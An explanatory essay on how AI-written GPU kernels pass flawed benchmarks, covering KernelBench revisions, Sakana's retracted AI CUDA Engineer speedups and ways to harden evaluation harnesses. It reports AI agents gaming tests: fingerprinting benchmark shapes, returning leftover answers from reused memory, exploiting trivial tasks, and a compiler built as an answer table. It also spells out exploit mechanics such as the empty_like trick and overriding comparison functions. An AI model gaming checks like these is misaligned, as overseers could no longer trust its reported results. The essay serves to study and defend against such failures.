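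A test suite is a partial specification that defines what the program must do, within a tolerance, only on the inputs it contains. If those inputs are drawn at random, passing also gives statistical evidence about other inputs from the same distribution. A GPU kernel that gives wrong results on a fraction f of that distribution passes five independent tests with probability (1 − f)⁵, which is 59% when f is 10%. With 95% confidence, five passes rule out only values of f above 45%. A hundred passes lower that limit to 3%.

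These figures apply to whole inputs. One input may hold millions of numbers, so a mistake that affects one number in a thousand will almost certainly appear in the first test. Extra inputs don't test other shapes, because KernelBench keeps the shapes the same throughout a task. Ouyang and colleagues fixed them because the best GPU kernel for a task depends on the shapes. Their sample task multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 one, and a program that works only for those sizes is a complete solution.

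### A missing term that passes

Suppose the reference program computes y = a + b·c for three long arrays. In the test inputs, a lies between 0 and 1, while b and c lie between 0 and 0.1. A candidate GPU kernel copies a to the output and ignores b and c.

The candidate's error is b·c, which is always below 0.01. KernelBench's original tolerance, 0.01 + 0.01·|y|, is at least 0.01, so the candidate passes on any number of such inputs. It is also faster, because it reads one array and writes one, while the correct program reads three and writes one. If moving data takes up most of the time, the speedup is about 2.

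The table shows one position in the arrays, first with a = 0.5, b = 0.08 and c = 0.09, then with all three numbers multiplied by a common factor.

| Factor | Correct y | Candidate's y | Error | Allowed at tolerance 0.01 | Allowed at tolerance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5072 | 0.5 | 0.0072 | 0.0151 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 1.5648 | 1.5 | 0.0648 | 0.0256 | 0.0026 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050007 | 0.005 | 0.0000007 | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |
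| −1 | −0.4928 | −0.5 | 0.0072 | 0.0149 | 0.0015 |

Either a tighter tolerance or larger inputs would expose the candidate's mistake. Tripling the inputs makes the missing term nine times as large but less than doubles the allowed error, while shrinking the inputs hides the mistake completely.

The company Wafer describes a GPU kernel that an AI agent wrote for a matrix multiplication followed by softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of fast shared memory, 256 more than the AMD chip allows, and ended up using uninitialized memory. AMD's software launched it anyway, and it returned garbage in 0.02 milliseconds. With 16,384 shares in a row, the average correct value is about 0.00006, while the test's absolute tolerance was 0.001, so garbage could pass as long as its values were small. The timing revealed the failure,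 because the matrix multiplication alone would have required far more operations per second than the chip can perform.

### KernelBench and its first revision

KernelBench has three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations, and whole neural networks. In several of its original tasks, the correct outputs hardly depended on the inputs. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 tasks when it re-ran the benchmark in 2025. In some of these, the outputs were smaller than the tolerance of 0.01, and in others the formula reduced to a constant.

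*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two examples of tasks that random inputs cannot test. The mean of a softmax is the same for every input of a given length, and relu(x − 2) is always 0 for x between 0 and 1 because ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The paper also identifies a GPU kernel that KernelBench had graded correct even though it read uninitialized memory whenever it used more threads than there were values to normalize.

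Stanford's version 0.1 repaired tasks where possible and replaced them only when no repair would work.

| Part of the benchmark | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes in Levels 1 and 2 | Each task now takes 1 to 15 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100. ReLU went from 0.013 to 6.97 | Launching the GPU kernel took up most of the measured time in dozens of tasks, which hid the difference between good and naive programs |
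| Level 1 | Corrected loss functions and scale factors, and replaced two tasks | Some outputs collapsed to nearly zero |
| Level 2 | Reordered steps and restored missing ones | Some steps cancelled out, such as a softmax after a global mean, which always gives 1 |
| Level 3 | Recurrent networks now take their hidden state as an input and return it | State leaked from one call to the next |
| Random inputs | Added an optional generator that draws from several distributions, some of them heavy-tailed or strictly positive | Inputs from a standard normal distribution can miss numerical bugs |

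The new generator is off by default, and the shapes are still fixed.

The revision also added a check for impossible speeds. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 can do at most 990 trillion per second in the 16-bit format of the example, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. A program whose reported time is below the larger of these two limits is not doing the work. The check catches Wafer's softmax but misses the candidate that drops b·c, which runs at a plausible speed.

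*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) still had to exclude three Level 2 tasks whose reference programs always return zero. One of them takes the largest value in each row and subtracts the mean of that single value, which gives 0 before the final step. Scientific Witchery's blog post *Kernelbench Agent* follows an AI agent through this task. The agent first submitted a working program with a speedup of 1.02. It then noticed that the answer is always zero and tried to return zeros, but it introduced syntax errors that it never fixed. Had the code compiled, it would have been correct, because returning zeros fully meets the specification, much as a two-line proof is enough for a vacuous theorem.

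### Changing the inputs after the search

Zhang and colleagues tested seven recent models on KernelBench with hidden variations of the usual inputs: the originals, the same numbers times 3, times 0.01, and times −1. They used a tolerance of 0.001. For ReLU, GPT-5.5 had written a GPU kernel that checks whether the input has the benchmark's shape and, if so, returns the input unchanged. That is correct for positive numbers, and the standard inputs were all positive. The program passed with a speedup of 374, and the negated inputs exposed it. (Stanford's notes give the normal distribution as the default, under which half the inputs would be negative and the trick would fail. The tasks that Zhang and colleagues ran evidently drew numbers between 0 and 1.)

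The hidden inputs affected 11.6% of problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, although a failed test alone isn't enough to determine whether the code took a shortcut or accidentally overflowed on large numbers.

A second correction mattered more for the scores. Recent Nvidia chips have special circuits for matrix multiplication, which PyTorch uses for ordinary 32-bit numbers only after the user changes a setting. KernelBench left the setting off, so a model could beat PyTorch by calling Nvidia's own library with the setting on. With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its programs were on average slower than PyTorch. On Level 2, the fairer baseline cut the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On Level 1, where simple operations make shortcuts easier, the hidden inputs alone cut it from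 1.37 to 1.17. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from an unfair baseline, which no correctness test can catch.

### How many accepted speedups hold up

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports a much higher failure rate. The researchers gave AI agents 43 KernelBench tasks and up to 100 rounds of revision. The agents saw how fast their GPU kernels ran in isolation. The researchers then used each kernel in training a full model and measured whether training got faster. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster in isolation but did not speed up training.

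The paper counts all of these as reward hacking, which is too broad. If a GPU kernel that takes up 2% of training time becomes twice as fast, training speeds up by only 1%, and timing noise can hide that. The figure therefore mixes exploitation with real improvements too small to notice. The trend over time is more informative because the verifier stayed the same. The gap between success in isolation and success in training grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100, according to Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), who reprint the paper as an appendix to *SpecBench*.

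The researchers also had agents review their own history for signs of cheating. The failure rate dropped from 78.5% to 61.5% when each step had a 15% chance of being followed by a review, but it didn't improve at 10% or 20%, so the drop may be mostly noise.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, examined each failure to find its cause. His 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography, use Metal, Apple's language for GPU kernels. In each search, a model revises a kernel for 10 to 15 rounds, and the program keeps a revision only if it scores higher on three visible configurations (combinations of problem size, parameters and data). The score is the share of the hardware's theoretical maximum speed, the "roofline" that *Metal-Sci* (2026) explains for the scientific tasks. A hidden configuration is used once, after the search ends.

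The searches with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 produced 53 wins, which Gallego defines as speedups of at least 1.05× over the starting program. On the hidden configuration, 16 of them (30%) either gave wrong results or ran at most 2% faster than the starting program.

| Kind of failure | Wins | What happened | Example, with speedup on visible and hidden configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
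| Gaming by fingerprinting | 9 | The program recognizes or depends on the tested configuration and runs slowly on others | Opus, a step in a cryptographic proof: 8.14, then 0.90 |
| Gaming with wrong results | 2 | Code that no visible test ever ran is faulty | Gemini, another such step: 36.5, then wrong |
| Overfitting | 3 | The program treats all configurations alike, but its method suits only the tested sizes or data | Gemini, sorting numbers into buckets: 6.87, then 1.02 |
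| Harmless | 2 | The improvement is real, but the starting program already ran near the hardware limit on the hidden configuration | Opus, a wave simulation: 1.26, then 1.00 |

In a typical example of fingerprinting, all the visible configurations had a parameter d equal to 2, and Opus wrote a fast path for that value, which it called "the benchmark case" in its explanation. The hidden configuration had d = 3. Opus complied with its instructions not to hard-code configuration values, since the GPU kernel reads d at run time and then branches on it.

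Nobody asked the models to game the test, and one case counted as gaming contains no branch. Opus rewrote a subroutine so that it ran twice as fast in the tested mode, which uses three copies of it per thread. The hidden mode uses fifteen copies, so it ran out of fast memory and fell to a third of the original speed. I would call this overfitting, as did a second grader who had not seen the first grades. Both graders were language models, and they agreed on 15 of 21 cases. Reclassifying the two cases on the boundary between overfitting and gaming lowers the gaming count from 11 to 9 of the 53 wins.

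The 30% could also be too low. Three task descriptions revealed the hidden configuration by mistake, and four winning programs contained a branch written for it. These programs passed, so Gallego counted them as successes. When he removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, the branches that resulted from them disappeared. In one case, GPT-5.5's speedup on the hidden configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68, but across all nine pairs of runs the number that passed rose only from 7 to 8.

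These results come from one Apple chip and one search per task and model. If the 53 wins were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. Gallego re-ran three of the searches. One again failed on the hidden configuration by almost the same amount, but through a different shortcut.

The two studies also use different standards. Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed because they regard a GPU kernel built for one shape as legitimate engineering. Gallego's task descriptions require programs that work for all parameters, so the same kind of branch counts as gaming. Failing a held-out test shows exploitation only if the specification covered that case.

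More search does not always lead to more failures of this type. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applied the workshop paper's design to agents that had been rewriting their own software. The later agents in the series produced fewer of these failures, even though the selection process never measured them. The researchers could not identify which rewrites caused the decrease.

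### The same gap outside GPU code

The workshop paper includes ten tasks from ALE-Bench, in which agents write C++ programs for scheduling, packing and similar problems. On these tasks, 46.8% of runs improved on the visible cases but not on the full private set. This is closer to ordinary overfitting, since both sets contain the same kind of problem.

*SpecBench* covers 30 larger programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping tables separately, while a held-out test runs a query that does both. The strongest and weakest agents alike passed nearly every visible test. The gap between visible and held-out pass rates widened with program size. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase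 in code, but program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that much of the gap comes from models failing to build a coherent program, not from exploiting the tests. Some cases are clearly exploits, though, such as one agent's C "compiler", which was a 2,900-line table of answers to the test inputs.

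They also examined CCC, a compiler that an AI agent had built under human guidance. Its developers had used a standard suite of C programs, and CCC handled those well. But it also accepted invalid programs, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. The suite contained only valid programs, so it did not test whether CCC would reject invalid ones.

### Stronger tests

The improvement that takes the least compute is to run more inputs. At KernelBench's upper limit of 15 milliseconds, a thousand runs of the reference program take 15 seconds. But a thousand more inputs between 0 and 0.1 would never expose the missing b·c. The extra inputs have to differ from the first ones in size, distribution or context.

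Gallego gives a bound on how many different configurations a search would need. Suppose N configurations come at random from the range that matters, and the search receives k bits of feedback about them. Then, with probability 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

r = B · √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N ),

where B is the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores. Ten rounds that each return one yes or no give k = 10. With N = 3 and β = 0.05, r is 1.33B, which guarantees nothing. Getting r down to 0.1B takes about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 if the search sees detailed timings as Gallego's did. This is a worst case, and real searches may do much better. At 15 milliseconds each, 530 runs take only 8 seconds, so the expense lies in inventing 530 configurations that matter.

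Hidden configurations should be hard to guess, and a model can guess a standard encryption parameter or a power of two. Two of Gallego's hidden sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed fingerprinting because they are not powers of two. He also recommends timing the program on the hidden configuration. Eight of the nine fingerprinting programs gave correct results there but ran slower than the program they replaced, so a correctness test would have passed them.

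Tightening the tolerance takes no extra computation, but it can reject good programs. *The FM Agent* (2025), on an AI system that optimizes code, lowered KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, citing the precision of 16-bit numbers. But neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart in the common 16-bit format, so a program that rounds its results to that format would often fail.

Property-based tests check relations that must hold for every input. For y = a + b·c, raising b by 1 must raise y by c. The candidate that ignores b and c fails this test when c exceeds the tolerance. It passes a test for another required property, that swapping b and c leaves y unchanged. The test writer has to choose properties that catch such errors, and a model that sees the chosen properties can write code that satisfies only those.

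Exhaustive testing works for some simple functions. ReLU takes one number, so a 32-bit version has 2³² possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. Testing them all takes about four seconds at a billion per second. Adding two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at the same rate.

### Proving that two programs agree

Formal equivalence checking reasons about all inputs together instead of testing them one at a time. A solver searches for an input on which the two programs differ, and either finds one or proves none exists. For short integer programs without loops, this often takes seconds. The difficulty rises steeply with loops, multiplications and threads that share memory. Ouyang and colleagues suggested formal tools as future work, but PyTorch often calls closed-source libraries, so there may be no reference code for the solver to read. Someone would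 first have to write down what the library is supposed to compute. Even then, a program proved equivalent to that reference would share any mistake in it.

Floating-point arithmetic raises a more basic problem, because exact equivalence is too strict a requirement. Near 100,000,000, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) is 1. GPU kernels gain much of their speed by adding numbers in a different order, so requiring identical results would rule out most of these improvements.

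Equality within a tolerance is not transitive, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, A may not be close to C. If a search compared each version of the code only with the previous one, the output could drift by 0.01 at each step and be off by 1 after a hundred steps. KernelBench avoids this by always comparing with the original.

A better specification would require the output to lie within some error of the exact mathematical answer, without using the reference program. The author then has to choose the range of inputs and the permitted error. A fixed error is too loose for a softmax with 16,384 shares, and a relative error is too strict when large numbers cancel and leave a small one, as in the sum above. The reference program itself may fail this specification. Gallego's cryptographic tasks use whole numbers and require every bit to match, so they need no tolerance. They still produced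 nine of the sixteen failures, because the visible tests never reached the faulty or slow code.

Superoptimizers, programs that search for the fastest machine code for a short task, combined tests with stronger checks long before language models. Massalin's 1987 superoptimizer tried instruction sequences in order of length and ran each on a few test inputs, which immediately eliminated nearly all the wrong ones. Massalin then inspected the rest by hand. STOKE, published by Stanford researchers in 2013, altered programs at random, used tests to guide the search, and passed promising candidates to a solver to prove them equivalent to the original. When the solver found a counterexample, STOKE could add that input to the tests. Testing first saves time, since a test takes microseconds and a proof may take minutes, and the proof, rather than the tests, establishes correctness. This worked because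 the programs were short and mostly used whole numbers. For floating-point code, the same group had to settle for bounding the error, and in many cases they searched for the worst input instead of proving the bound.

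## The AI CUDA Engineer and its retracted speedups

The best-known false speedups came from a search that relied on tests alone. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. The announcement claimed speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch, as quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI (2025). Within days, users found kernels that passed Sakana's check without doing the required computation, and the company apologized.

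### From PyTorch code to an archive of GPU kernels

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe a pipeline with four stages, which they ran on all 250 KernelBench tasks:

1. Conversion: a language model rewrites the PyTorch program as a plain function that takes all its parameters as inputs.
2. Translation: a model writes a GPU kernel for that function, and the harness compares its output with PyTorch's. If the GPU kernel fails, a model summarizes the error and the system tries again, up to ten times.
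3. Optimization: an evolutionary search runs for ten rounds and tests four candidates in each. The prompt shows up to five correct GPU kernels from earlier rounds, ordered from slowest to fastest.
4. Archive: the system stores what it has found. For a new task, it retrieves the GPU kernels whose PyTorch code is most similar and gives them to the model as examples.

The optimization stage used four models from three companies. Some prompts were requests to combine the strengths of several earlier GPU kernels. Each task cost about $15 in model fees and took less than two hours.

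The archive let the system translate 6 of 15 operations it had previously failed to translate, although three of the six ran at only 1% to 3% of PyTorch's speed. By the end, the archive held 30,615 GPU kernels, of which 17,481 had passed the harness's correctness checks.

Every stage after the first test builds on what the harness accepted. If the harness mistakenly accepted a GPU kernel with a 100x speedup, the next prompt would include it as the best example so far, and the system could reuse it from the archive for other tasks.

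### Medians and maxima

The version of the paper dated 20 February 2025 already admits that the system had cheated. Sakana must therefore have edited it after the first release, and some of the figures may have changed. It compares the GPU kernels with ordinary PyTorch and with PyTorch's own compiler, which speeds up a program automatically:

| | Against ordinary PyTorch | Against compiled PyTorch |
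|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the GPU kernel was at least as fast | 186 of 250 | 149 of 250 |
| Median speedup on those tasks | 1.52 | 2.24 |
| Median speedup on all tasks | 1.34 | 1.49 |

These medians are far below the advertised range. Only four of the 70 tasks in the paper's charts of highlights show a speedup of more than 10x over ordinary PyTorch. The abstract mentions the two most striking kinds of task, fused 3D convolutions and multiplication by a diagonal matrix, with speedups of at least 50x.

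The bar for success was also low, since a GPU kernel only had to match PyTorch. For ResNet-18, a well-known image-recognition network, the first translation was C++ code that called PyTorch's own convolution routines, and its speedup was 1.04. The search then replaced the last two steps of each block, an addition and a ReLU, with a single GPU kernel, and later versions reached about 1.4. This is a normal optimization, and a gain of this size is believable.

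### How an empty program passes

The memory exploit is easiest to see in a program that does nothing at all. Suppose the task is to apply ReLU to a large array x, so the output has the same shape as the input:

```
torch::Tensor forward(torch::Tensor x) {
  torch::Tensor y = torch::empty_like(x);  // reserves memory, writes nothing
  return y;
}
```

`empty_like` reserves a block of memory and leaves whatever was in it. In a typical faulty harness, the test then goes like this:

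1. The harness draws random inputs and runs the PyTorch reference program, which writes its answer to a block of GPU memory.
2. The harness copies the answer to the computer's main memory for later comparison and releases the block. PyTorch keeps released blocks for reuse and does not erase them.
3. The candidate asks for an output array of the same size. PyTorch hands it the block it has just released, which still holds the reference answer.
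4. The candidate returns the array untouched.
5. The harness compares the array with its saved copy, finds no difference, and marks the candidate correct.
6. The harness times the candidate. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the empty program takes 0.02, it records a speedup of 100.

Testing on more random inputs doesn't catch the exploit, because the answer left in memory always belongs to the current inputs. A tighter tolerance doesn't catch it either, because the error is exactly zero. An error of exactly zero is a clue, since two programs that calculate in different ways usually differ in the last digits, but it isn't proof, because a translation that calls PyTorch's own routines can also match exactly. Overwriting the memory with junk before the candidate runs would prevent the exploit.

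A kernel that does only part of its work can also benefit from the fault. Suppose a bug makes a GPU kernel launch only a hundredth of the threads it needs. It fills a hundredth of the output correctly, the rest still holds the old answer, and the kernel runs up to 100 times as fast as it should. A search that selects for speed would keep this kernel and build on it. An ordinary mistake followed by selection is enough to explain the result, although Sakana wrote that the system had found a way to "cheat".

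### What users found and what Sakana confirmed

TechCrunch reported on 21 February 2025 that users on X had tried Sakana's GPU kernels and not gotten the claimed speedups. One user tested an example that Sakana had listed as 150 times faster than PyTorch and found it about three times slower. The two figures differ by a factor of about 450, which is far too large to be timing noise.

Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got very different results, which he said should have made the team stop and look for the cause. He also thought it implausible that straightforward CUDA code could beat Nvidia's tuned library routines by such margins.

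The 20 February paper has similar inconsistencies. For a task that combines a 3D convolution, group normalization and a mean, one table lists a speedup of 112 for the first translation and 85 for the optimized version. A chart shows speedups of 129 and 112 for optimized versions. A search that keeps the fastest correct program should not end with a slower program than it started with, so at least one of these measurements is unreliable.

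Sakana responded in a statement on X, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, a community wiki page, reproduces. The company thanked the user @main_horse for identifying the problem and confirmed two kinds of loophole. A memory exploit in the evaluation code let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and there were also unspecified exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized, promised a revised paper, and announced changes to its correctness tests and timing code that would eliminate "many" of the loopholes. An update in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a news article on Hackster, took this to mean that the system might still cheat.

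The edited paper changes the wording to "a small percentage of cases", and neither text includes a count. Even a small percentage could matter a lot, because a search reports the fastest kernels, and kernels that used the exploit would tend to be among them. If 1% of the 17,481 accepted GPU kernels had used it, that would be about 175 kernels.

Sakana also had some warning. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which appeared six days before the date on Sakana's paper, left out defective KernelBench tasks. Lange and colleagues cited that work but used the tasks unchanged to compare their results with the original benchmark. They wrote that they had checked their top GPU kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs and looked for trivial code. Those checks can't have been enough, whether they came before or after the announcement.

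According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, Ha said preliminary results put the real gain closer to "10% to 100%". That is a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times in the announcement's units.

### The revised paper

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the corrected work in September 2025 as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, from parts of common neural networks. It tests each GPU kernel with several starting states and input shapes and measures running time in more than one way. Some tasks cover the backward pass, the calculation used to adjust a network during training. During translation, the system now treats a GPU kernel as wrong if its error exceeds 0.00001, a thousandth of KernelBench's original tolerance.

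They also added language models that read each candidate before it runs, one to find compilation errors, one to find bad memory access and one to find wrong numbers. Their accuracy was 82%, 80% and 73%, on sets of only 30 GPU kernels, half of them good and half bad. The models are too unreliable to certify a program, but this system uses them only to choose which four of eight candidates go on to the hardware test. In forward passes (ordinary runs of a network), they raised the share of valid candidates from 55–70% to 80–85%.

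For the old benchmark, they listed the tasks in KernelBench's first two levels that they considered contaminated. A task went on the list if any of these applied:

- All its outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01.
- Its outputs hardly varied between random seeds, or hardly depended on the input.
- Its outputs were nearly uniform along some dimension.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the reference program inefficient or partly redundant.

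The lists contain 88 of the 200 tasks. The table compares the two papers.

| | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline speedup | 10 to 100 | Up to 2.5 on the new tasks |
| Typical speedup on KernelBench | Median 1.34 on 250 tasks | Mean 3.13 on 200 tasks, 1.49 without the contaminated ones |
| Largest speedup shown | 129 | 124, now described as fake |
| Models in the search | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 |
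| Model fees per task | $15 | $5 |

The September figures come from a new run with newer models, so they don't show how many of the 186 original successes would pass a sound test. A mean and a median aren't directly comparable either. Still, the typical gain was modest both in February and after the correction, and the retraction mostly removed the extreme results.

All four tasks with speedups above 10 in the February charts are on the September list:

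| Task | Highest speedup in February | Reason for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 57 | Inefficient reference |
| 3D transposed convolution, mean, softmax, tanh | 85 | Output hardly depends on the input, and inefficient reference |
| Matrix multiplication, sum, maximum, average, log-sum-exp | 21 | Inefficient reference |
| 3D convolution, group normalization, mean | 129 | Output hardly depends on the input |

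The last task applies group normalization, which subtracts the mean from each group of numbers, and then takes the mean of the result. With default settings, the answer is always zero apart from rounding.

Closing the memory loophole therefore fixed only part of the problem. Sakana had announced that fix in February, but the new run still averaged a 3.13x speedup on the uncorrected tasks. If both means give each task equal weight, the 88 excluded tasks averaged about 5.2x.

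The exclusions may also be too broad. About 60 of the 88 tasks are on the list only because a language model criticized the reference program. A GPU kernel that beats an inefficient reference can be correct and fast, but its speedup shows little about how it would compare with a competent programmer's code. The mean of 1.49 therefore excludes some real improvements along with the false ones.

### Two GPU kernels behind the fake speedups

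The revised paper prints the code of two GPU kernels as examples of cheating. They ran 51 and 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Neither uses leftover memory, and both return the right answer on the benchmark's inputs.

The first multiplies a matrix by a diagonal one, which only requires scaling each row by one number. The reference program does a full matrix multiplication, including all the zeros. Most of the speedup comes from skipping this unnecessary work, which is an obvious optimization.

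The printed code also has a bug. It processes 128 columns at a time and writes a zero wherever it runs past the last column. The matrix is stored row by row, so those zeros land at the start of the next row. With 1,000 columns, for example, the program processes 1,024 and writes 24 zeros from each row over the next one, which may overwrite correct results depending on which thread writes last. KernelBench's fixed shapes don't trigger the bug because 4,096 columns is a multiple of 128.

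The second GPU kernel is for the 3D transposed convolution in the table above. The task applies softmax to a single number, which always gives 1, then takes tanh and multiplies by a constant. So the correct output is always tanh(1), about 0.76, times that constant. The kernel contains all the convolution loops but never uses their result, so a compiler can delete them. The code includes a comment that the softmax of a single value is always 1.

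Fixing the harness fault behind the memory exploit would not stop these two programs, because they exploit the task specifications. They pass because the tasks are trivial or compare the result with a slow baseline.

On the new tasks, speedups reached 2.5x for forward passes and were smaller for backward passes. The search still measured speed on a single shape. When Lange and colleagues tested the GPU kernels on other shapes, those for layer normalization and for a linear layer with ReLU lost some of their speedup, while the ResNet block kernel kept its speedup.

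Other groups' results fall in the same range. On METR's filtered version of KernelBench, its agent averaged a speedup of 1.81 with OpenAI's o3-mini, and 2.01 when METR took the best model for each problem. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes a later agent from the PyTorch team that averaged 1.56 on the benchmark's 100 basic operations. These figures also depend on the choice of reference, as GPT-5.5's speedups did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

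### The fastest possible program

A short calculation makes Beyer's doubt about the tuned libraries precise. Tri Dao, who created the widely used FlashAttention GPU kernels, reportedly put Sakana's results at about 30 times the theoretical maximum. In general form, the time limit in Stanford's speed check for KernelBench is

t_min = max(W / P, D / B),

where W is the number of operations, P the chip's peak rate, D the amount of data that has to travel to or from the GPU's memory, and B the speed of that memory. The highest possible speedup is the reference program's time divided by t_min.

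For Stanford's example, the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100 (the chip Sakana used), t_min is 0.138 milliseconds. If a GPU kernel were 150 times as fast as PyTorch, PyTorch would need at least

150 × 0.138 ms = 20.7 ms.

PyTorch would then be using less than 0.7% of the chip's peak rate. This is hard to believe, because PyTorch runs such multiplications with a library that Nvidia has tuned for its own chips. If the library reaches half the peak rate, the multiplication takes 0.276 milliseconds, and no replacement can be more than twice as fast.

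The same reasoning limits the possible speedup without any measurement of the candidate. If the reference does only necessary work and uses a share u of the peak rate, the speedup cannot exceed 1/u. Sakana's February paper gives 35% of the H100's peak for FlashAttention 2, a well-optimized GPU kernel for language models, and 75% for its successor. Nothing on that chip could therefore beat FlashAttention 2 by more than a factor of 2.9, or its successor by more than 1.3.

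The limit is generous because, as Stanford notes, it assumes perfect use of the chip's matrix circuits and no delay in launching the program. Even a result close to it therefore warrants checking. Sakana also reported that its models struggled to use those circuits at all, so their realistic limit is much lower.

The number of necessary operations depends on the task. When both matrices are lower triangular, with only zeros above the diagonal, about five sixths of the multiplications involve a zero, and a good program can skip them. This cuts t_min to 0.023 milliseconds. Against a reference that multiplies everything at half the peak rate, the maximum speedup rises from 2 to 12, which still rules out a 150-fold speedup.

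For the diagonal matrix, the limit rules out few speedups. Scaling the rows of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 32-bit numbers takes hardly any arithmetic, but the program has to read 67 MB and write 67 MB, which takes 0.040 milliseconds at 3.35 TB per second. The reference does a full multiplication, and KernelBench's settings kept it from using the special matrix circuits. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second without those circuits, so the reference needs at least 2 milliseconds. A speedup of 51 is therefore physically possible at that size.

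The GPU kernel that returns 0.76 times a constant would also go undetected, since the only necessary work is to write the output. Counting the operations in the reference program instead would flag it, because no chip could carry out the whole convolution that fast. The reference program's count is better for screening. It sometimes flags a correct program, as it would here, but anyone who follows up will find either a false accept or a task that needs repair.

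## Hardening the evaluation harness

Sakana's harness failed because a GPU kernel under test could read memory that still held the right answer. That fault is easy to fix, but developers must run GPU code to time it, and while it runs, the code can often access much more than leftover memory.

### Why code can reach its own judge

Comparator can export a finished proof as text and recheck it away from the contestant's code, but a harness for code optimization has to run the candidate program. In the simplest design, one Python process loads the candidate, runs the reference program, compares the outputs and reads the clock. Python lets code replace functions used elsewhere in the same process, so the candidate can replace the ones that compare outputs and read the clock.

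| What the candidate can reach | How a false accept arises | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that the reference program used | The candidate returns the leftover answer | Clear the memory between runs |
| The process that runs the checker | The candidate changes the comparison or the score | Run it in a separate process, as a user with few permissions |
| Files holding the expected answers | The candidate copies them | Run it before those files exist, or where it can't read them |
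| The clock | The harness records too short a time | Measure the time from another process |

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, combines several of these repairs. Its harness ignores any compiled program the agent leaves behind and builds a new one from the source code. It runs that program as a user who can neither read the expected outputs nor write the score. It also stops the agent's processes before calculating the score. Some tasks rely on public test suites that an agent could have memorized, so the harness also uses altered versions, for example with different account balances in tests of Ethereum software.

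### Repairs for GPU code

Wafer's softmax kernel that requested too much shared memory had a reported speedup of 104.89. The harness already ran each GPU kernel several times to compare timings, but it discarded the outputs. When the team retested the suspicious kernel by hand, it passed again.

The team then made the harness save the outputs and require them to match bit for bit whenever the inputs were the same. The faulty kernel failed this check because it read data beyond its memory, and that data changed between runs. Wafer also began releasing PyTorch's cached memory between timed runs, because stale data in the same place could make the outputs match by accident. A newer version of AMD's software blocks the kernel from launching, but the new check also works on the older version.

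This check compares a program with itself, so it needs no tolerance. A program that returns the same wrong answer every time still passes. A legitimate program can fail if its threads add floating-point numbers to a shared total in whatever order they finish, because the rounding then varies from run to run. Wafer is a vendor, and its post describes one GPU kernel but doesn't report how many others the check caught or wrongly rejected.

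Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StitchCUDA*, describe a team of AI agents that writes GPU programs, and they added review of the code itself. They first repaired nine KernelBench tasks with degenerate outputs. In the task whose answer is always zero, their planning agent had sometimes noticed this and told the coding agent to fill the output with zeros. They then trained the coding model with the reward

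R = C · (1 − H) · min((s + 0.3)(1 + r), 5).

Here C is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise, s is the speedup, and H is 1 if the review finds major cheating. The term r runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and comes from a language model's scores for the code, including one for avoiding exploits.

The cap of 5 on the reward limits the damage when the reviewer misses a fake speedup. With r = 0, a real speedup of 2 earns 2.3, while an undetected fake speedup of 124 earns 5 instead of 124.3. Training still favours the fake, but by a factor of about 2 instead of 54. The reviewer was Qwen3-32B, the model that training started from, so the two may share blind spots.

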